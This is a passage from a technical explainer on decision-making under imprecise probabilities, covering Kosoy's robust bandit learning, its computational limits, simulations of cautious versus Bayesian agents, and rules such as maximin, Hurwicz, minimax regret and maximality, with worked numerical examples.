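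Kosoy answered that the agent's list does not contain the exact truth, but probably contains a hypothesis that correctly describes part of the truth. We could start with a prior over exact models that favours simple ones. No agent could compute with this prior, so we would then replace each model with a manageable set that contains it and carry the model's weight over to the set. This explains where the weights come from, but it will not persuade anyone who already doubted the prior over exact models.

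Kosoy also suggested that the weights can be read as priorities instead of beliefs. For each hypothesis, the agent's regret is the best worst-case value that any policy has under that hypothesis, minus the worst-case value of the agent's own policy. Regret can't be negative, so if the weighted average of the regrets is at most 0.001, the regret under a hypothesis with weight 0.1 is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and under one with weight 0.001 it is at most 1. Complicated hypotheses take longer to learn, so the agent gives them less weight and accepts a looser guarantee. Someone who doesn't want to choose exact weights can use a credal set of weights. Kosoy's papers on regret mostly avoid choosing weights by proving bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class.

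Another reader suggested dropping the prior and choosing the policy whose maximum regret over a credal set of environments is smallest. Kosoy objected that this leaves non-realizability unsolved, and the reader agreed. Regret would be measured against an agent that knows the exact environment, and no agent can do nearly as well as that if much of the environment is too complex to learn.

Another argument for sets over exact models concerns computation. Solomonoff induction, one Bayesian ideal, covers every computable model and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No computer can carry it out, so a real agent would have to keep to models that have short descriptions and take little compute to run. Kosoy points out that expecting the truth to be among them means believing that the whole universe can be simulated with little compute. With sets, it is enough that the universe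 has some regularities that are simple to describe and take little compute to use.

### Robust bandits, round by round

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how fast an agent can learn which set holds. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options ("arms") and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Kosoy replaced the fixed but unknown reward distribution that each arm has in the standard version with a fixed but unknown credal set. Later papers call this version robust bandits.

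The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. One of them, h*, is true. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from h*(x). Its choice can depend on the arm and on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

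The adversary stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, so it needn't be a person. In one of Kosoy's examples, two roads lead out of a neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Every day the learner sets the traffic lights at the two crossings and then sees how many people drove on each road. The expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total to the beach and cinema are both constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change with the weather, the films on show or the lights.

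Suppose there are 300 trips on the crossing road and 600 to the beach or cinema, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. If every red light lasts 30 seconds, drivers wait 7.5 seconds on average at each crossing, and the total wait is 600 × 7.5 + 300 × 15 = 9,000 seconds, however the 600 trips divide. Cutting the beach road's red light to 20 seconds and raising the cinema road's to 40 gives a total of 7,000 seconds if everyone goes to the beach, but 13,000 if everyone goes to the cinema. No other setting has a lower worst-case total than equal lights. But if the crossing road carried 600 trips, red lights of 40 seconds on both leisure roads would give the lowest worst-case total. The learner therefore needs to know how many trips use the crossing road and how many go to the beach and cinema combined, but not how many go to each.

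### Regret against the best guarantee

Let V* be the highest worst-case value that any arm has under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − E[total reward].

The benchmark is someone who knows h* but doesn't know what the adversary will do. If everyone goes to the beach for a month, a learner that keeps the lights equal has no regret by this definition, even though the other setting would have saved 2,000 seconds a day.

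Work on adversarial bandits uses a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed arm in hindsight. Whatever permitted choices the adversary makes, the arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least V* per round on average. An algorithm with low hindsight regret therefore also has low regret against V*. The standard algorithm Exp3 keeps hindsight regret to about √(K · T) for K arms, so a robust bandit with few arms usually needs no new method.

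Light durations, however, form a continuum, and drivers may change their routes abruptly when a red light exceeds some length. The reward then has no regular relation to the arm, and no learner can guarantee low hindsight regret. Kosoy's weaker benchmark makes a guarantee possible in such cases. But under this benchmark, a learner can have no regret and still receive very little reward. In the extreme case, where the true hypothesis permits everything and no arm guarantees more than any other, every policy has zero regret.

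The guarantee is stronger when several hypotheses in the class fit the adversary's behaviour. The bound holds for every true hypothesis, so the learner does nearly as well as the best guarantee among them. Adding a vaguer hypothesis to the class doesn't lower this benchmark, though it may slow the learning.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a reason to study such learners that comes from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. An AI system acting for its users has to learn about people and other AI systems that may be as complex as it is. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, so when Alice and Bob both use good strategies, at least one of them may be relying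 on a false assumption. Robust bandits allow for this kind of ignorance, but the paper's theorems concern a much simpler problem, and Kosoy and Pathak describe their work as a small step.

### How fast the regret grows

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the data. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeatedly plays the best arm under that hypothesis. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis holds and pessimistic about the outcomes it allows. If the rewards match the guarantee, they are at least as good as V*, because the true hypothesis was also on the list. If they fall short, the average outcome must lie outside what the selected hypothesis allows, and the learner can shorten the list.

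With this algorithm, regret grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly halving when the number of rounds quadruples. The regret bound also grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, but it doesn't depend on the number of arms.

If the problem has a gap, regret grows only logarithmically in T. A gap means that whenever a hypothesis would lead the learner to play a worse arm, the average outcomes that hypothesis allows for the arm are at least some fixed distance from all those the true hypothesis allows. The learner then discovers its mistake quickly. For some two-player games with unknown payoffs, this logarithmic bound is better than the √T bound for Exp3, though its constant is large.

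These bounds need strong assumptions. Each credal set must consist of all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. "The beach and cinema trips total 600 on average" is such an equation, but "at most 25 of the balls are red" is an inequality. Each average outcome confines the true hypothesis to a lower-dimensional surface if the constraint is an equation, but only excludes a region if it is an inequality, and the adversary can then pick outcomes that exclude very little.

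Kosoy constructed a family of problems in which the equations approach inequalities as the number of rounds T grows. If the arms are directions in 21-dimensional space, regret in this family grows at least as fast as T^0.9, and in higher dimensions the exponent gets closer to 1. Most of the sets described so far come from inequalities, such as limits on a probability or balls around a model. An agent that already has such a set can still use it, but learning which of many sets is right may take far longer than the √T bound suggests.

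The bandit setting also leaves out lasting consequences. Each round offers the same arms, so a bad choice loses only one round's reward and the learner can always recover. According to Kosoy and Pathak, *Regret bounds for robust online decision making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives regret bounds for a broader setting that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, where an action can change the situation the agent faces next. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 work shows that a computer could do the learning in a reasonable time.

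### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this case, the set of arms is a ball, the set of outcomes is another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome.

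For example, suppose the arm x is a number from −1 to 1, the outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the equation is y₁ = θx with θ unknown. If θ is 0.6, playing x = 1 fixes the expected y₁ at 0.6 and leaves the expected y₂ free between −0.8 and 0.8. With the reward 2y₁ + y₂, this arm guarantees 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, while x = −1 guarantees only −2, so the learner needs to learn the sign of θ.

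The algorithm combines each arm and outcome into one point, (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the points with permitted expected outcomes all lie in one linear subspace. The learner doesn't know this subspace and sees only noisy outcomes, so it keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations it considers possible. Unlike most confidence sets, which shrink as data come in, the ellipsoid starts small and stretches when an average outcome falls outside it. A small set of possible outcomes makes an arm's worst case look good, so the learner starts optimistic and corrects itself when an arm does worse than expected. It never has to learn about permitted outcomes that the adversary doesn't use.

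In a simple version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds and then checks the average outcome. Some blocks cause a stretch, which at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid. The determinant has an upper limit, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of n. The blocks that cause them may have poor rewards, but there are few of them. In the other blocks, the average reward falls short of V* by about 1/√n, the size of the noise, which adds about T/√n to the regret in total. The best block length is about T^(2/3), and regret is then also about T^(2/3).

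The final algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty. It plays the arm with the highest score

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ],

where y ranges over all outcomes and p is the squared distance of (1, x, y) from the origin in units of the ellipsoid, so that p = 1 on its surface. Economists' penalties for leaving a set of models have the same form. The learner recalculates the average outcome ȳ after every round and ends the block as soon as n · p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds so far in the block. An arm that behaves very differently from the record can therefore lose its place after a few rounds, and one that behaves as expected can keep it for thousands.

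Up to constants and logarithms, a block of n rounds adds at most λ + n/λ to the regret. There are about ln T blocks, and their lengths sum to T, so total regret is at most about λ + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this bound about √T. For a million rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the simple version, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, and that they wrote the detailed proofs with AI systems over many drafts.

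No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The adversary can use one fixed distribution for each arm, which makes the problem an ordinary linear bandit, and Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved this lower bound for linear bandits in 2008.

The constant can be large. In the small example, suppose θ is 1 and the learner plays x = 1. The line y₁ = 1 touches the disc at a single point, so the expected y₂ must be 0. If θ were 0.99, the expected y₂ could be as low as −0.14, so a small error about the hypothesis changes the guarantee much more. The theorem excludes hypotheses that come too close to touching the ball in this way by requiring a margin S between 0 and 1. The bound contains the factor (1 + 1/S)², which is 121 for S = 0.1.

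Choosing an arm also takes computation, since the learner has to maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints. The problem isn't convex, but an algorithm Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves such problems in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

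The balls matter for the speed of the algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak examined what happens when one part of the problem changes:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex | Still efficient, with Exp3 on the corners |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The outcome's coefficients in the equations depend on the arm | NP-hard |

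A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The arm with the best guarantee can be hard to compute when the arms form a cube. In one example, each arm assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every point in a network. For each link between two points, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the expected outcome in proportion to the difference between their numbers. The reward is a further coordinate, which the adversary can make as low as the ball of outcomes allows. Larger fixed coordinates leave less room for a low reward. The arm with the best guarantee therefore assigns −1 or 1 to each point so that as many links as possible join opposite signs. Finding such an assignment is a standard NP-hard problem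 called MAX-CUT. For 50 points, the cube has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners, each of which is a possible assignment.

In this example, finding the best arm is hard even though the learner already knows the hypothesis. Learning can't be easier, because anyone with a fast learner could find the best arm by running that learner in a simulation of the known hypothesis and seeing which arms it ends up playing.

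The hard case with a simplex of outcomes causes the most trouble for applications, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. For example, a doctor's patients may recover early, late or not at all. The calculation is easy with three outcomes, but the hardness result concerns how the computation grows as the list gets longer. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm still has regret of order √T in this case, so the data would be sufficient even where the computation is infeasible.

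Kosoy and Pathak give an example in which learning is hard even though the best arm is easy to find for a known hypothesis. The hypothesis is a hidden group of k people, and the best arm is simply to name that group. In every round the adversary shows the same network of acquaintances, in which the members of the hidden group all know one another. A learner earns the full reward only by naming k people who all know one another, so low regret requires finding such a group in the network, which is again NP-hard.

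## What caution costs, and the decision rules in between

An agent that guards against the worst gives something up whenever the worst doesn't happen. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues measured both this loss and the benefit of caution. They programmed a small infra-Bayesian agent, which they describe as the first of its kind, and compared it with Bayesian agents on simple bandit problems.

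### A bandit with a trap

One of the two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, every pull of the 0.7 arm has a small chance of losing 1,000. The 0.3 arm is the same in both kinds of world.

Each Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky. The cautious agent has a prior over which arm is better but not over whether the world is safe or risky, so it judges each policy by the worse of those two cases. An agent's regret is how much worse it does, in expectation, than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world.

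| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm that currently looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, its median regret was 595.2, which is hardly better.

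The figures fit 100 rounds and a 1% chance of the loss on each pull. The trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm, so the cautious agent typically pulls it once, while working out which arm is which, and then avoids it. In a safe world, it avoids the better arm in the same way and loses 0.4 on each of the remaining 99 pulls.

The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, typically for 60 or 70 rounds. Its prior only had to put the probability of a risky world below 4%. Above that threshold, a Bayesian avoids the trapped arm even after finding that it pays better, because its expected payoff falls below 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian with a prior probability of 10% or 50% would have behaved much like the cautious agent, in safe worlds as well as risky ones.

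The size of the loss matters too. If the trap's loss were 100 instead of 1,000, pulling the trapped arm once would add 0.6 in regret, not much more than the 0.4 from needless caution.

### A bandit with intervals

In another experiment, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. An unknown mechanism chooses new chances before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one. The cautious agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per pull, which occurs when the first arm's chance is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4.

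Each Bayesian agent in this experiment is certain of one corner of the permitted region. An agent certain of the wrong corner pulls the first arm and can lose 0.5 per pull. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would have chosen the second arm, as the cautious agent does. They use the experiment to show that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply. Few Bayesians would start certain of a corner, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 is weak evidence against averaging.

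The cautious agent also never switches to the first arm, even if that arm has paid better for a thousand pulls.

### How much such simulations can settle

Aryal and colleagues presented their work at a workshop and called it a proof of concept. It covers only problems with finitely many outcomes, in which one action doesn't affect the next situation. A study like this can show that an algorithm runs and behaves as the theory predicts. For instance, when there was no ambiguity, the new agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian.

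Such a study can't show how often people's priors are badly wrong, because the experimenters choose both the prior and the share of risky worlds. If we take the medians at face value, caution gains 600 in one setting and loses 39.2 in another, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the first setting is the real one is more than about 6%. But an agent that could estimate that chance could have included it in its prior.

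Other simulations also don't compare maximin directly with Bayesian averaging. The credal players in Peden and colleagues' coin-betting games didn't use maximin. In Löhr and colleagues' driving task, the agent that crashed relied on a point estimate of the danger, whereas an agent using a Bayesian average would have given some weight to a crash before seeing one.

Löhr and colleagues also tested their cautious classifier on medical images corrupted at five levels of severity. It matched or beat two other risk-averse methods and an earlier credal method on the average of the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses. Its average performance was slightly worse when the corruption was mild and better when it was severe. None of those methods was a plain Bayesian average either.

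### One far-fetched possibility

The trap in the bandit was real in most of the worlds where caution helped. Critics of maximin are more concerned with cases where the danger almost certainly isn't real. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked the philosopher John Rawls for assuming that people would use maximin to choose the principles of a just society if they didn't know their own place in it.

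In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York has two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of flying is death, maximin picks the New York job however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or get married. Harsanyi thought maximin's basic fault was a lack of continuity, because the choice depends entirely on an unlikely event no matter how small its probability becomes.

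This objection is decisive against maximin over outcomes, but maximin over a credal set still averages over outcomes within each distribution. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 4 and death −1,000,000. If the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, flying to Chicago has a worst-case expected value of about 9, so the maximin agent flies. That value falls smoothly as the upper limit on the probability rises, and the agent switches to the New York job only when the limit reaches about six in a million.

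A version of the objection still applies if the set includes even one distribution with a crash probability of one in 100,000. The agent then stays in New York because of that distribution alone, even if the agent considers it absurd. A defender can reply that an absurd distribution shouldn't be in the set. This helps when data or known odds limit the set, as they do for air travel. Otherwise the agent has to judge which distributions are too far-fetched, so the set's boundary is again arbitrary. Penalties for distance make the cutoff more gradual, but someone still has to choose the penalty.

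Harsanyi also claimed that whenever maximin and expected utility recommend very different actions, maximin is the unreasonable one. His everyday examples, such as the risk of a plane crash, don't establish this, because people have a good idea of the odds. Ellsberg's urns are a harder case for him, since many people who have thought about them side with maximin.

### When every option looks terrible

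A related objection is that a wide credal set makes every option look bad. In the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a critic argued that maximin becomes useless when the set is wide enough to make up for missing knowledge, because every option then looks catastrophic and the agent can only choose the least catastrophic one.

Choosing a policy depends only on how the policies rank, so low values alone don't prevent a sensible choice. Suppose a town can build one of two flood defences, and a dam upstream may burst.

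| | Dam holds | Dam bursts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence against ordinary floods | 90 | −1,000 |
| Defence against a burst dam | 50 | −999 |

If the probability of a burst could be anything up to 0.5, the worst-case values are −455 for the defence against ordinary floods and −474.5 for the other, so maximin still picks the first. It switches only when the upper limit passes 40/41, or about 0.976. If the set allows every probability from 0 to 1, the town therefore gives up 40 in the likely case to gain 1 in a disaster that neither defence can do much about.

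So the objection is right about extremely wide sets, at least when the worst cases differ slightly between options. Kosoy's weights between credal sets are one way to limit the damage. Another participant in the discussion once considered imprecise probabilities ad hoc, but came to find them natural when the environment contains an adversary or someone wants a worst-case bound. An adversary makes the worst case more likely by looking for weak points, which a dam does not do.

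### Weighting the worst and the best

Several rules that use a credal set or a list of models are less cautious than maximin. To compare them, suppose a variable policy is worth 10 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, and a steady policy is worth 3 under both. The credal set contains the two models and all their mixtures. Maximin picks the steady policy because its worst-case value is 3, while the variable policy's is 2.

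In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases:

H(π) = α · max over P in C of V(π, P) + (1 − α) · min over P in C of V(π, P).

Here α is a degree of optimism between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives maximin, and α = 1 gives a rule that ranks policies by their best case alone. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, calls these two extremes Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax, their usual names in the literature on imprecise probability. The variable policy has value 2 + 8α, so Hurwicz's rule picks it when α is above 1/8.

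The rule can also fit betting behaviour that maximin can't. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the mix of colours in an urn, so the chance of drawing any given colour could be anything from 0 to 1. With α = 0.3, a bet on a colour is worth 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 from an urn with two colours in equal numbers but more than the 0.1 from an urn with ten. The agent therefore avoids the unknown urn when there are two colours and prefers it when there are ten, as people tend to do, according to Hill.

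The main weakness of Hurwicz's rule is that it ignores everything between a policy's best and worst values. Suppose there are 100 models. One policy is worth 10 under 99 of them and 2 under the last. Another is worth 10 under only one of those 99 models and 2 under the rest. The first is at least as good under every model, yet Hurwicz's rule ranks them equal for every α, as does maximin. Far-fetched models can also mislead the agent in both directions, because the rule counts absurdly good predictions as well as absurdly bad ones. The evidence also doesn't determine α.

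### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative was to judge a policy by how much better the agent could have done. Over a credal set, a policy's largest regret is

R(π) = max over P in C of [ max over π′ of V(π′, P) − V(π, P) ],

where π′ ranges over the available policies. The benchmark is the best available policy for someone who knows which member of the set is true. The agent picks the policy with the smallest R.

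| Policy | Regret under model 1 | Regret under model 2 | Largest regret | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variable (10 or 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Steady (3 or 3) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Maximin picks the steady policy, giving up a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret counts the missed gain as a loss, so it picks the variable policy.

Minimax regret also handles the flood defences well. The defence against ordinary floods does only 1 worse than the alternative if the dam bursts, while the alternative does 40 worse if the dam holds. The agent picks the defence against ordinary floods even if the probability of a burst could be anything from 0 to 1, because a burst is nearly as bad under either option and so adds little to the regret.

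In the trap bandit, by contrast, minimax regret leads to the cautious choice. If an agent knows which arm is better, its possible regret per pull is 9.6 for choosing that arm and 0.4 for choosing the other.

The weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on options the agent doesn't choose. Suppose a third policy becomes available, worth −50 under model 1 and 10 under model 2. The best available value under model 2 rises from 3 to 10, so the variable policy's largest regret becomes 8. The steady policy's largest regret stays at 7, and the new policy's is 60. The agent therefore switches from the variable policy to the steady one because of an option it doesn't take. Choosing at random among the policies doesn't help, because no mixture of the three has a largest regret below 7.

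The benchmark is also hard to get close to when the set contains environments too complex to learn, which is why Kosoy measured regret against the best guarantee instead.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that gives the models weights, as a Bayesian does, but discounts policies whose expected utility varies between models. The value of a policy is

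φ⁻¹( Σ w(μ) · φ(V(π, μ)) ),

where φ is an increasing function that reflects the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian value. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as utility rises, then losses under bad models count for more than equal gains under good ones.

With φ(x) = −e^(−ax), the value becomes −(1/a) · ln[Σ w(μ) · e^(−a · V(π, μ))]. The number a measures ambiguity aversion. If both models have weight 1/2, the variable policy has these values:

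| a | Value of the variable policy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (Bayesian average) | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| No limit (worst case) | 2 |

The steady policy is always worth 3, so the agent switches to it when a exceeds about 0.69. The same formula gives Hansen and Sargent's penalised value when applied to the utilities of individual histories, but here it applies only to the models' expected utilities. A policy that yields a utility of 10 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin has an expected utility of 6 under every model, so its value is 6 whatever a is.

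This rule answers Harsanyi better than maximin does. If model 2 has a weight of 0.1%, an agent with a = 1 values the variable policy at 8.6, so a far-fetched model makes little difference. The agent switches to the steady policy when the weight on model 2 reaches 37%, whereas a Bayesian would wait until it reached 87.5%.

The drawback is that the agent needs prior weights, which someone facing Knightian uncertainty says they can't provide. The agent also needs a curve φ. As a approaches infinity, the weights stop mattering as long as they aren't zero, but then far-fetched models can again determine how a policy is evaluated.

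The agent must also decide which uncertainty lies within the models and which between them. With a = 1, an even chance of 10 or 2 is worth 6 if it comes from a coin and 2.7 if it comes from not knowing which model is right. The critic in the online discussion made this objection to credal sets, and it applies equally to smooth ambiguity aversion. The division is clear for a coin and an urn, but for a forecast of next year's economy it may depend on how the forecaster happened to write the models down.

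### Rules that leave several options open

The rules so far give every policy a number. Maximality and E-admissibility don't, and may leave the agent with several acceptable options.

Under maximality, the agent rejects a policy π if another available policy is better under every member of the set, that is, if some π′ satisfies

min over P in C of [ V(π′, P) − V(π, P) ] > 0.

E-admissibility is stricter. The agent keeps π only if at least one member P makes it the best available policy:

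V(π, P) ≥ V(π′, P) for every available π′.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules, like maximin, reduce to maximising expected utility when the credal set has one member.

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the first of three policies is worth 10 under one model and 0 under the other, the second is worth 0 and 10, and the third is worth 4 under both. Neither of the first two beats the third under both models, so maximality keeps the third. But whatever the weights on the models, one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 5, so E-admissibility rejects the third. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two, maximality also rejects the third, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 5 under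 both models.

*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) gives an example with five options and three states. The third state is no more likely than the first and has a probability of at most 0.3.

| Option | Utility in the three states | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
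| 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5, 1, 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 2.9 | 5 |

Maximin and minimax regret both pick option 4. Maximality and E-admissibility both reject only option 5, since each of the other four is best under some member of the credal set. With hundreds of options, the list of options not rejected may be too long to be useful.

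Nakharutai and colleagues therefore let the agent limit how many options it keeps. In one version of their rule, the agent chooses which options to keep so that one of them has the smallest possible regret against the options it discards. With a limit of one, it keeps option 4. With a limit of two, it discards option 4 and keeps options 1 and 2, because option 2 is the one that can beat option 1 by the most. Once option 2 is kept, no discarded option can beat option 1 by more than 1.4. If the agent kept options 2 and 4 instead, the smallest regret among the kept options would be 1.5.

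### Is it a fault to leave the choice open?

Anthony DiGiovanni defends maximality in *Should you go with your best guess*. He argues that an agent should narrow its options only as far as its evidence supports, and then choose among those that remain on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on total consequences. His main example is someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe. If an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, the increase adds slightly to the evidence for the pause but needn't settle the question.

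The choice between the variable and steady policies shows the same insensitivity. Maximality permits both, and if the variable policy's value rises by 0.9 under each model, to 10.9 or 2.9, the agent still has no preference between them. A Bayesian who had been exactly indifferent would now prefer the variable policy.

The critic in the online discussion objected that maximality permits almost anything once the credal set is wide. DiGiovanni accepts that it permits a great deal when an agent tries to judge the effects of its actions on the whole future. He attributes this to the ambition of the project and thinks an unwelcome result is no reason to adopt more precise beliefs. This is a fair defence of the beliefs, but it doesn't help an agent that cares only about its effects on the whole future, because the rule still leaves its choice undecided.

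*A note against the maximality rule*, a competition entry on an online forum, raises a different objection. It says that an agent whose probability for a claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 uses only the two endpoints, although the interval was supposed to describe many possibilities. That is true of any comparison between two options, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and it is also true of maximin. With more options, E-admissibility can depend on the interior of the set. In the example with five options, option 4 isn't best at any corner, but it is best when the three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

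Under interval dominance, an agent prefers an action only if its worst case beats the alternative's best case. The entry suggests reading maximality this way, as a principle of caution, but interval dominance rules out fewer options than maximality does. If one policy is worth 10 under the first model and 2 under the second, and another is worth 9 and 1, maximality rejects the other policy because it is worse under both models. Interval dominance keeps both, because the first policy's worst case, 2, is less than the other's best case, 9.

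Leaving options open can also lead to bad results when choices come one after another. *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness* reports that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen faults maximality for permitting an agent to refuse both of two bets like Elga's when the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. As with E-admissibility, applying the rule to whole policies avoids this.

### What each rule needs and promises

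Every guarantee in the table depends on the truth being in the set, or on the models and weights being right. The last column shows the choice between the variable policy (10 or 2) and the steady one (3 or 3).

| Rule | Input besides utilities | Promise | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian averaging | Models and prior weights | The highest expected utility on average over the models | Variable, if model 2 has a weight below 7/8 |
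| Maximin | A credal set | The highest guaranteed expected utility | Steady |
| Hurwicz | A credal set and a degree of optimism α | The best weighted average of floor and ceiling, with no guarantee unless α = 0 | Variable, if α is above 1/8 |
| Minimax regret | A credal set and the full list of options | The smallest possible shortfall from the best option on the list | Variable |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Models, prior weights and a curve φ | The highest average after a discount for disagreement between models | With equal weights and φ(x) = −e^(−ax), variable if a is below 0.69 |
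| Maximality | A credal set and the full list of options | No choice that another option beats under every member | Either |
| E-admissibility | A credal set and the full list of options | A choice that is best under at least one member | Either |
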